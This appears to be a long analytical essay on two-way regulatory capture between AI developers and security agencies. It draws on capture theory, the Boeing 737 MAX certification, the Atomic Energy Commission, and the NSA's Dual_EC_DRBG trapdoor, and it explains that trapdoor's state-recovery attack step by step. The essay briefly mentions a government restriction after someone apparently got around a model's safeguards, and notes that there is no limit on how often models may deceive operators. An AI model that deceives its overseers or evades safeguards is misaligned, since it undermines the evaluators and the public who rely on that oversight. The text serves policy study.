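# Two-way regulatory capture between AI companies and security agencies

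## What regulatory capture is and how it can run in both directions

Regulatory capture occurs when a party with a stake in public oversight steers it away from the public interest and toward its own. Usually that party is a company and the overseer is a civilian agency. But defense and intelligence agencies do part of the oversight of the most capable AI models, and they also want to use those models. The companies and the agencies that oversee them can therefore each influence the other.

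The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office, evaluates models that developers hand over voluntarily, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The office has to rely on the developer's own account of any danger its tests miss. Dependence can also run the other way, as it does for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Citing the company's disclosures to investors, 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026) reports that the US government accounted for 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 and no other customer for more than 10%. These figures cover the whole government and the whole company, including its rocket business. The government can also declare SpaceX ineligible for new contracts. A developer could exploit gaps in CAISI's tests to make a model look safer than it is, and a government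 buyer could exploit SpaceX's reliance on its contracts to get changes in an AI model that no law entitles it to. The existence of these dependencies doesn't prove that anyone has exploited them.

### Three accounts of capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, in which he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it then works mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can use this power to get cash subsidies, a bar on new rivals, curbs on substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek a bar on new rivals. Oil import quotas, for example, cost American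 consumers about $5 billion a year. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer to the business.

He tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks hurt railroads most on short hauls, so he expected stricter limits in states with short rail hauls, and found them. The length of rail hauls, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

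That correlation with what the railroads wanted does not necessarily show that they got their way, and a fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to the rule of inference behind the argument, which Stigler stated elsewhere: "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for a beneficiary will find one.

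Their own, stricter definition requires that regulation be directed "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest was, specifically enough that others could refute it. They must also show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry, and that the industry's deliberate acts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

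Much of the famous evidence for capture fails this standard. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the railroads could make the commission useful to themselves. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer predicted. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let in a single new trunk airline since 1938, comes closest to a full demonstration, though they find proof of the airlines' own action elusive.

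Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing both it and its agency. Because the degree of capture depends on the effect on the public, a regulator who considers only the industry's interest can still be weakly captured if the rules do enough good. People who find some capture often conclude that the regulation should be abolished, but under weak capture, which Carpenter and Moss expect to be fairly common, abolition would leave the public worse off.

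Stigler worried about industries obtaining rules that benefit them. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules or enforcement weaker than legislators intended or the public interest warrants. Corrosive capture fits AI better for now, because the United States has few binding rules on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) that an incumbent could use against its rivals.

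Regulators can be captured without bribes or job offers. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) describes officials who come to share the outlook of the people they regulate, through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world". He names three mechanisms: regulators listen more readily to people they see as their own kind, to people of higher standing, and to people in their social circle. Much of his evidence comes from experiments, such as one in which Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. He also gives an anecdote from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's regular regulator.

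Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, because officials might always have reached the same view on the merits, but he still wants people to guard against it. Carpenter and Moss accept the mechanism but, as with other forms of capture, require that firms set out to shape the officials' thinking for private gain. That standard seems right for an accusation of capture but too demanding for the design of an agency, which can take precautions against friendly habits without accusing anyone.

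### Security agencies as overseers

A drug regulator has roughly one relationship with the firms it oversees. It sets conditions and checks that the firms meet them. A security agency, meaning a defense, intelligence or cyber-defense body, can have several relationships with AI companies at once. It buys models for its own operations and recruits from the same small pool of specialists as the companies do. It can classify what it learns and its reasons for acting, and it can punish a company without a fine by shutting it out of government business.

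Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it has supported the US military since June 2024 and was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the Defense Department formally notified the company in March 2026 that it and its products were a supply-chain risk. Such a finding restricts government use of a supplier's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

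Three months later the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers working inside the agency. Ferreira relays that report in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026). By the end of June, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 because the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Different parts of the government clearly had different aims.

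An AI company with a security agency contract has reason to please the agency. If the agency's operators come to depend on the company's model, the agency also has reason to be lenient about the model's faults. The same contract can therefore give each side influence over the other.

The public bodies that matter most are these:

- The US Defense Department, or Pentagon, runs the armed forces and buys for them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth prefers the name Department of War.
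- The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and helps to protect the US government's own.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards, including those for cryptography.
- CAISI, part of NIST, tests AI models. Until June 2025 it was the AI Safety Institute.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, administers export controls.
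- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian networks.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, in the science and technology ministry, tests models for the UK government.
- GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency, the rough counterpart of the NSA. Its National Cyber Security Centre advises government, business and the public on defense against attacks.

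NIST, CAISI, the export bureau and the AI Security Institute are civilian bodies. They are relevant here because they share staff, tests or information with the security agencies, or make decisions on security grounds.

### Capture by agencies, and a test for both directions

Stigler briefly mentioned the reverse case, writing that an industry may manage to use the state for its purposes or may be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes". He did little to develop the idea, and his example of a plainly burdensome measure was heavy taxation of whiskey and playing cards. Carpenter and Moss accept that an interest other than industry, such as a labor union, can be the captor, but they concentrate on industry.

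Security agencies can capture AI companies as well as be captured by them. In capture by agencies, defense or intelligence agencies steer a company's research, products or releases outside open and lawful procedure. The agency has its own interest, perhaps in getting a tool or in keeping a software flaw unrepaired. In capture by companies, the more familiar direction, AI companies shape the agencies or rules that ought to constrain them.

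Capture by an agency is harder to judge, because national defense is itself a public purpose. Unlike an oil refiner, a defense department can plausibly claim to act for the public, and it will often be right. The definition therefore depends on procedure: whether a statute, a published order or a court authorized the steering, and whether anyone outside the agency with the power to stop it knew about it. No definition will settle every case in advance. A secret program under a judge's review, for example, is lawful but not open.

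A contractor that obeys a lawful, public order is not captured, even if the order is harsh or foolish. Asking for a rule is not capture either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes submissions in which OpenAI proposes a voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector, and Google calls for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Carpenter and Moss count federal preemption of state rules among the favorite tools of recent deregulation, so such requests deserve attention. But they remain advocacy unless the companies' actions cause policy to move against the public interest.

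Four questions turn the definitions into a test.

| Question | Capture by companies | Capture by agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Who gained? | A company got lower costs, less scrutiny or protection from rivals | An agency got a capability, access or a delay that served its own operations |
| What changed? | A rule, a test, or a decision to enforce or not | A research plan, a product, a release or a limit on use |
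| By what act? | The company lobbied, paid, hired, threatened or withheld facts in order to get the change | The agency paid, threatened, asked in private or withheld its reasons, without open legal authority |
| Against what public purpose? | The aim that the law sets for the overseer | The aim of the oversight, or the legal limits on the agency |

A banking case from Kwak shows how hard the last two questions are to answer. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over the late fees on her credit card. While the case was in the courts, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that left Citibank subject only to the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. The bank clearly gained and the policy clearly changed, which answers the first two questions.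 But Kwak concedes that the regulator may simply have read the statute that way, and that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules might have made credit cheaper. The last two questions therefore remain open, and capture is suspected but not shown.

An incomplete example of capture in the agency direction comes from June 2026, when the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, the government gave no specifics. The restriction certainly happened, but it is unclear who gained from it, and preventing misuse is a legitimate purpose. The Cairo Review infers from the kind of episode it was that the NSA was probably among the agencies involved.

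An influence is documented when a letter, contract, filing, ruling or first-hand account shows the act. It is inferred when the record shows only a motive and a convenient result. Carpenter and Moss accept that their high standard of proof will miss some real capture. It will probably miss more in the direction where agencies can classify the evidence, so a lack of proof in that direction is weaker evidence against capture, though it does not prove that capture happened.

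### Graduated oversight

Governments acquire the means to steer a company gradually. In 2024, AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke named this process "soft nationalization". They expected Washington to use separate policy levers as security worries grew, rather than take the companies over in a new Manhattan Project, as many people then imagined. They thought a takeover unlikely because AI had more than a trillion dollars of private funding and a takeover would start a legal and political fight. They sketched thirteen sets of levers. The milder ones include requirements to report large training runs, and the stronger ones include officials stationed permanently inside companies, security clearances for researchers, and government seats on boards. They presented these measures as a forecast and did not recommend any of them.

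The label is too strong for the mildest cases, since a reporting duty or a single contract is ordinary government business. "Graduated oversight" is a plainer name for state control that grows in steps, through testing, reporting, contracts and release conditions, but stops short of ownership. Since 2024, the US government has set up voluntary testing of new models up to 30 days before release, under an executive order of June 2, 2026. It has also restricted Fable 5.

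The Cairo Review concludes that "soft nationalization is already underway" and expects it to proceed in stages. Governments first see what companies are doing through evaluations and reports, then attach conditions to certain releases or customers. Classified development work and military dependence on particular models follow. Each stage changes the opportunities for capture. When an office sees only what companies show it, companies can influence it mainly by selecting the facts. Once officials can delay a release, companies have more reason to lobby them, and officials have something to trade. Once a military depends on a model, each side can badly hurt the other, and much of the relationship is hidden from the public.

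### Five channels of influence

Influence in either direction travels through information, people, money, threats and secrecy.

Oversight starts with information. An information asymmetry exists when one side knows facts that the other needs to judge or bargain. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley on agencies that act in good faith but depend on what companies tell them and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". A company can also overwhelm an agency with more technical detail than its staff can process. Security agencies, in turn, know things about foreign attackers and secret operations that companies don't. A company that hears of a grave threat from an intelligence official usually has no way to check it.

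The revolving door is the movement of people, with their knowledge and loyalties, between an agency and the companies it oversees or buys from. Kwak counts 148 former employees of US financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. He also worries that where such moves are normal, regulators and lobbyists are much the same people at different points in their careers. Engineers on loan to an agency raise a similar concern, and it can also be unclear whose instructions they follow when their employer and the agency disagree.

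Money seems to give the buyer the advantage, though a sole or hard-to-replace supplier also has some power. Semafor reported that SpaceX warned investors it might put its own plans for orbital data centers ahead of new government work, and that this could affect its relations with regulators. Economists usually treat money in capture as an implicit bribe. Between an AI company and a security agency, the money is more often payment under an ordinary contract, which makes its influence harder to separate from the purchase.

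Firms and agencies can both influence each other with threats, even if those threats would fail in court. Carpenter and Moss describe firms that use the prospect of political or legal retaliation to deter regulators who want to serve the public. In the other direction, Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic told investors its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers may delay or forgo purchases in the meantime. Other companies can read that warning, and if one quietly drops a limit on military use to avoid the same treatment, there will be almost no evidence of its reason.

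Secrecy protects the other four. Companies have trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, agencies have classification, and the June 2026 order provides for both when the government tests a model before release. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a published method for breaking into power grids would help attackers. But secrecy also hides weak tests, favors and private requests to change a product, and the people who could judge whether it is justified are mostly those who imposed it.

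## Boeing, nuclear power and regulators that depend on the companies they oversee

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new airliner may carry passengers in the United States, but the manufacturer nearly always knows the aircraft better. For more than fifty years, the agency has therefore let some of the manufacturers' employees check compliance on its behalf. Aviation regulators in other countries do the same, and for a long time the results looked good. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. Then two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board.

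The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how the FAA came to approve the MAX. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that gathered about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed Boeing's engineering and management and called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Some of their evidence supports that charge, but much of it shows instead that the FAA no longer understood what it was approving.

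### How Boeing came to certify its own work

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it, some of them employed by manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, a program that authorizes companies instead of individuals. An experienced company such as Boeing then chooses and manages these engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, called "authorized representatives". It paid and supervised them, and its managers acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to limit the number of inquiries the specialists received.

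The FAA meant to delegate routine work to Boeing and keep anything new or critical for itself. On the 737 MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, but 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

A shortage of expertise helps explain the drift. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. It assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programs, and some of them were new to the work. An office that small couldn't review everything, so it delegated more of the review to Boeing.

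But engineers learn an aircraft largely by working through its safety analyses. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, concluded that the office's engineers "may not have had the technical insight, due to lack of involvement", to judge compliance. Engineers without that insight have difficulty noticing which features are new or dangerous, and have to rely on the company to point them out. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and didn't focus on the flight-control software that later figured in both crashes because Boeing didn't list it. A feature that nobody has flagged looks safe to delegate, and each task the FAA delegated gave its engineers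 one less chance to learn.

The FAA let Boeing approve even the safety analyses for that software. The agency had initially kept responsibility for the analysis of the stabilizer, the movable surface on the tail, but in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's submission and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the analysis of the flight-control computer because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March.

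Audits were supposed to catch safety problems that delegated reviews missed, but the inspector general had found in 2015 that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up paperwork errors instead. In February 2017, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors, which had jobs to protect, correctly warned that moving staff from early review to later audits would let unsafe designs into passenger service before the audits took place.

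### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabilizer. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger, repositioned engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. As first designed, MCAS acted only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found poor handling near stalls at lower speeds, Boeing let it act at low speed too and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. It could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the MAX carried two. Boeing's earlier version, on an Air Force tanker, used two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation.

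Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS. The company told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators and had called it new. FAA test pilots flew the 2016 redesign. But other people at the agency, who made the decisions that mattered, lacked several facts:

- In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Several authorized representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. No rule required them to.
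- In 2016 an authorized representative asked whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. Boeing made minor adjustments and did not pass on the concern.
- Boeing did not update the certification plans after the redesign, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing learned of the change only after the first crash.
- Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA's training specialists to let Boeing delete MCAS from the flight manual. They agreed, unaware of the redesign. The committee could not establish whether he knew of it himself.

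Boeing had a motive to play down MCAS because it wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show that employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which was technically accurate, and an authorized representative agreed. When the committee asked about the meeting, Boeing replied that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but did not mention that the name was for internal use.

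On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, the same sequence brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Whether the FAA was captured

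Boeing clearly gained from lower costs and a lighter review, and the 2013 minutes show that it acted deliberately. The company also admitted, in a January 2021 deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year. But misleading a regulator isn't the same as capturing it, since a regulator can be honestly trying to do its job and still lack the facts.

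Better evidence of capture comes from cases in which the FAA's specialists did see a hazard and their managers sided with Boeing. The committee cites disputes over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. A retired FAA engineer also testified that a colleague at the agency had proposed putting the 787's lithium batteries in a steel container, but that managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who judged it unnecessary. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a steel container. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the staff who received the survey answered it, and dissatisfied staff may have been more likely to respond.

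Partisanship doesn't explain these findings. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Other readings are possible. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), the two senior Republicans on the House panel responded to the first findings of the Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG) by stressing that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind it needed another look. In February 2021, the OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but it also found a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and a structure that did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. By then Boeing and the FAA had both defended the MAX as compliant,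 which the House staff took as proof that the rules themselves were defective.

If this was capture, it was weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because even with these failures, passengers were far better off with the FAA than they would have been with no regulator. In the case of MCAS, there is better evidence that the FAA depended on Boeing and that Boeing concealed information than that the agency served Boeing on purpose.

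### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a company such as Boeing, and to give those employees advisers inside the agency. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems, including software that moves the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates any finding on a critical design, it must check the design's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law also sets penalties for supervisors who interfere with these employees, protects whistleblowers and authorizes money to hire specialists.

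Early reports were mixed at best. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices were still short of staff and that delegated engineers still risked undue pressure. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who had led the House investigation, asked the inspector general to look into the FAA's "refusal to exercise proper oversight" after Boeing had knowingly delivered aircraft whose warning about disagreeing sensors did not work. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law found that Boeing had reorganized to give its representatives more independence, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough rankings.

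Boeing also won relief from one of the law's deadlines. The law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after the end of 2022, which would have blocked two more MAX models. Boeing argued that pilots were safer with the same cockpit across the whole family, and Congress lifted the deadline in return for two safety improvements. This was open lobbying of an elected legislature, which isn't enough on its own to show capture, but it shows that a reform can be weakened long after public attention has faded.

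On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four retaining bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal. In 2025 the board put the main blame on Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It also faulted the FAA for failing to act on repeated problems with Boeing's records of removed parts. The head of the FAA had already told the Senate that the agency's approach had been "too hands-off".

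The law dealt mainly with approving designs, and this was a factory failure, so the accident doesn't show that the new certification rules failed. But the FAA's oversight of factories had the same weakness as its approval of designs. It checked documents that Boeing produced, so it couldn't see a removal that Boeing had never documented. After the accident, the agency put more inspectors in the factories and capped MAX production. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. This is a sensible compromise because the inspectors maintain their skills by continuing to do the work.

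The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. The inspector general still lists two as open. One of these covers how the FAA should handle new technology in old aircraft models, which was the root of the MCAS problem.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had plenty of technical knowledge, whereas the FAA lacked knowledge that Boeing had, but the AEC also had a stake in the success of the industry it regulated. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb program. It made nuclear weapons, held a monopoly on reactors and kept nearly everything about them secret. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage a civilian industry and to protect the public from its hazards. From then on, the same five commissioners oversaw weapons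 production, promoted power reactors and licensed them.

The conflict affected what the AEC published. In 1957 it released an estimate that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1964 and 1965 its experts revised the study for the larger reactors that utilities were planning, and put the figure as high as 45,000. The AEC considered such an accident extremely unlikely. It withheld the revision until 1973, when a lawyer for its critics threatened to sue. The agency's internal papers show concern about the public's reaction, and military secrecy can't explain the delay because the study was about civilian plants.

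The best-documented safety dispute concerned emergency cooling. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. For small early reactors, engineers counted on the containment building to hold the melted core. By the mid-1960s, experts advising the AEC could no longer promise that the building would do so for larger reactors, so safety came to depend on the emergency core cooling system, designed to flood the core with fresh water.

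In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC contractors in Idaho tested emergency cooling after a pipe break, using a small model with an electrically heated core nine inches long. Nearly all of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe. Manufacturers reasonably objected that such a small model might not behave like a real reactor, but their own confidence rested on computer calculations that nobody had checked against a large-scale test. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that let licensing continue. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics based near Boston, attacked the rules, and the AEC opened public hearings in January 1972.

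The hearings ran into 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Some of the most damaging testimony came from researchers at the AEC's own laboratories in Tennessee and Idaho, who said under questioning that they doubted the calculations. The hearings also revealed that the regulators had little control over the evidence, because they depended on the AEC's reactor development division for safety experiments. Its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to building a new type of reactor. The AEC took safety research away from him in 1973.

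At the end of that year the AEC issued final rules that lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious calculations. Larger tests in Idaho from the late 1970s onward showed that emergency cooling worked better than those calculations predicted. The reactors were probably safer than the critics had feared, but the AEC did not know this when it licensed them.

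Stephen Hanauer, a safety official at the AEC, proposed that the agency stop approving a type of containment that uses water or ice to absorb steam. In a memo of September 1972, his fellow safety regulator Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive but objected that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". No company had to ask for that answer, since the agency's mission included the success of the industry. Hendrie's objection seems to reflect the shared outlook that Kwak calls cultural capture.

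### What the 1974 split changed

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, partly because of disputes like these and partly because the oil crisis had created demand for a single energy agency. It moved weapons and reactor development to what later became the Department of Energy, and licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC opened in January 1975 with its own research office and no duty to promote nuclear power.

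The split is a classic case of separating functions, and its defenders can point to decisions that would have been much harder for the AEC. In March 1979, for example, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had used a faulty method to calculate whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. The shutdowns cost the utilities a lot of money, but the NRC had no reactor program of its own to protect.

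Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. That isn't surprising, since the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and Hendrie was its chairman at the time. Inheritance is harder to use as an explanation for the NRC's later handling of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection, then let the owner run it until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

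Other critics think the NRC became too cautious because an agency that takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity will keep adding requirements. President Trump took this position in an executive order in May 2025, complaining that only two of the reactors authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors. Congress had already told the agency in 2024 to add efficiency to its mission. Regulation only partly explains why so few reactors opened. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and utilities were already canceling orders before the Three Mile Island accident.

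The NRC may well have been too lenient with old plants and too slow with new ones. A shutdown imposes an immediate cost on a company that the staff deal with every week, whereas the harm from not building a reactor is spread over many people who will never know about it. Protection for incumbents, the explanation Stigler might have given for slow licensing, doesn't fit well because established utilities and manufacturers have pressed for faster licensing themselves. The split removed the legal conflict of interest, but it could not have done much about either bias.

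### Limits of the comparison with AI

Investigators could say what had gone wrong at Boeing because aviation had settled standards. FAA guidance already held that the failure of a single part should not cause a catastrophe, and MCAS depended on a single sensor. Reactor engineers argued over emergency cooling for years, but they agreed on what had to stay cool and eventually on a temperature limit. Frontier AI developers have no comparable limit for how often a model may deceive its operators, or how much help it may give an attacker. When an AI testing office passes a model, outsiders therefore have little to compare the decision with, and both leniency and excessive caution are harder to prove. The office may also have to delegate testing to the company for a time, if nobody outside knows how to run the tests.

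Aircraft also fail visibly. Each 737 MAX crash left wreckage and flight data, and foreign regulators grounded the plane before the FAA did. Harm from an AI model may leave no such evidence, or the evidence may be on the developer's servers.

Like a security agency that oversees AI, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted the technology it was judging. But the AEC owned the laboratories and had invented much of the field, so utilities at first depended on its knowledge. AI companies hold most of the expertise in their field, so a defense agency that tests their models could have a conflict of interest like the AEC's and also lack expertise, as the FAA did.

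## How the NSA shaped a cryptographic standard and a company's product

Boeing understood its aircraft better than the FAA did, but in cryptography the government had the advantage for decades, because the NSA had far more expertise than most companies and more than NIST, the civilian standards institute. In 2006 NIST standardized Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had supplied and that contained a mathematical trapdoor. The security company RSA made it the default in BSAFE, a library of cryptographic code that other developers build into their own products. This is the best-documented case of an intelligence agency shaping a civilian standard, although some important parts of the account are still inferred.

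### What a random-number generator does

Encryption depends on secret numbers that outsiders can't guess. A computer collects a little real randomness from its hardware, and a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many random-looking numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and at each step uses it to compute an output and a new state. The rules are fixed, so anyone who learns the state once can compute the outputs that follow, at least until the software mixes in fresh randomness.

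Some of a random number generator's outputs are public. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, each side sends the other some random values unencrypted, then uses more random numbers to make the secret keys. A safe generator must therefore make it infeasible to work back from an output to its internal state.

### The trapdoor

Dual_EC_DRBG works on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Any two points can be added to give a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP, and a computer can do this quickly even if s is 256 bits long. When NIST adopted the algorithm, nobody had published a practical way to find s from P and sP.

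The standard specifies two public points, P and Q. If the current state is s₁, and x( ) means "the x-coordinate of", the generator computes:

- the output, r₁ = x(s₁Q), from which it discards the first 16 bits
- the next state, s₂ = x(s₁P)

Each calculation is hard to reverse, but the relationship between P and Q creates a weakness. On this curve, there is always a number d such that P = dQ. Finding d from the points alone is as hard as breaking the curve, but whoever chose the points could have known d from the start. P was the curve's usual base point, so a designer could pick a secret number e, publish Q = eP, and easily calculate d from e.

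Someone who knows d and sees the whole of r₁ can then find the next state in three steps:

1. Put r₁ into the curve equation to find the matching y. This gives the point R = s₁Q. (Two values of y fit, but both lead to the same answer.)
2. Multiply R by d. Since dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ), the result is s₁P.
3. Take the x-coordinate of s₁P, which is s₂.

The attacker never learns s₁ and doesn't need it, because s₂ is enough to compute everything that follows.

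Discarding 16 bits gives very little protection. The generator releases 240 of the x-coordinate's 256 bits, so the attacker has only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values to try. About half match no point on the curve. Each of the others gives a possible next state, and the attacker keeps the one that correctly predicts the next output.

In *Dual EC* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen describe how they and other researchers tried the attack on real software. They didn't know d for the official points, so they substituted their own pair. On a small cluster of 16 processors, they took under three seconds to break a connection that used the C version of RSA's library. The Java version took up to 64 minutes because it revealed less consecutive output, so they had to guess 32 bits instead of 16.

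### How the algorithm became a standard

The 2006 standard lists two NIST employees as its authors. No document published at the time seems to have named the NSA as the source of the algorithm. John Kelsey, one of the two employees, confirmed years later that it came from the NSA.

In October 2004 Kelsey had asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the secret that opens the trapdoor. Johnson added that Q could also have been generated the way standard base points are, which would have made it much harder for anyone to know the key. But the NSA had "kyboshed this idea", and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that the significance of this hadn't registered at the time.

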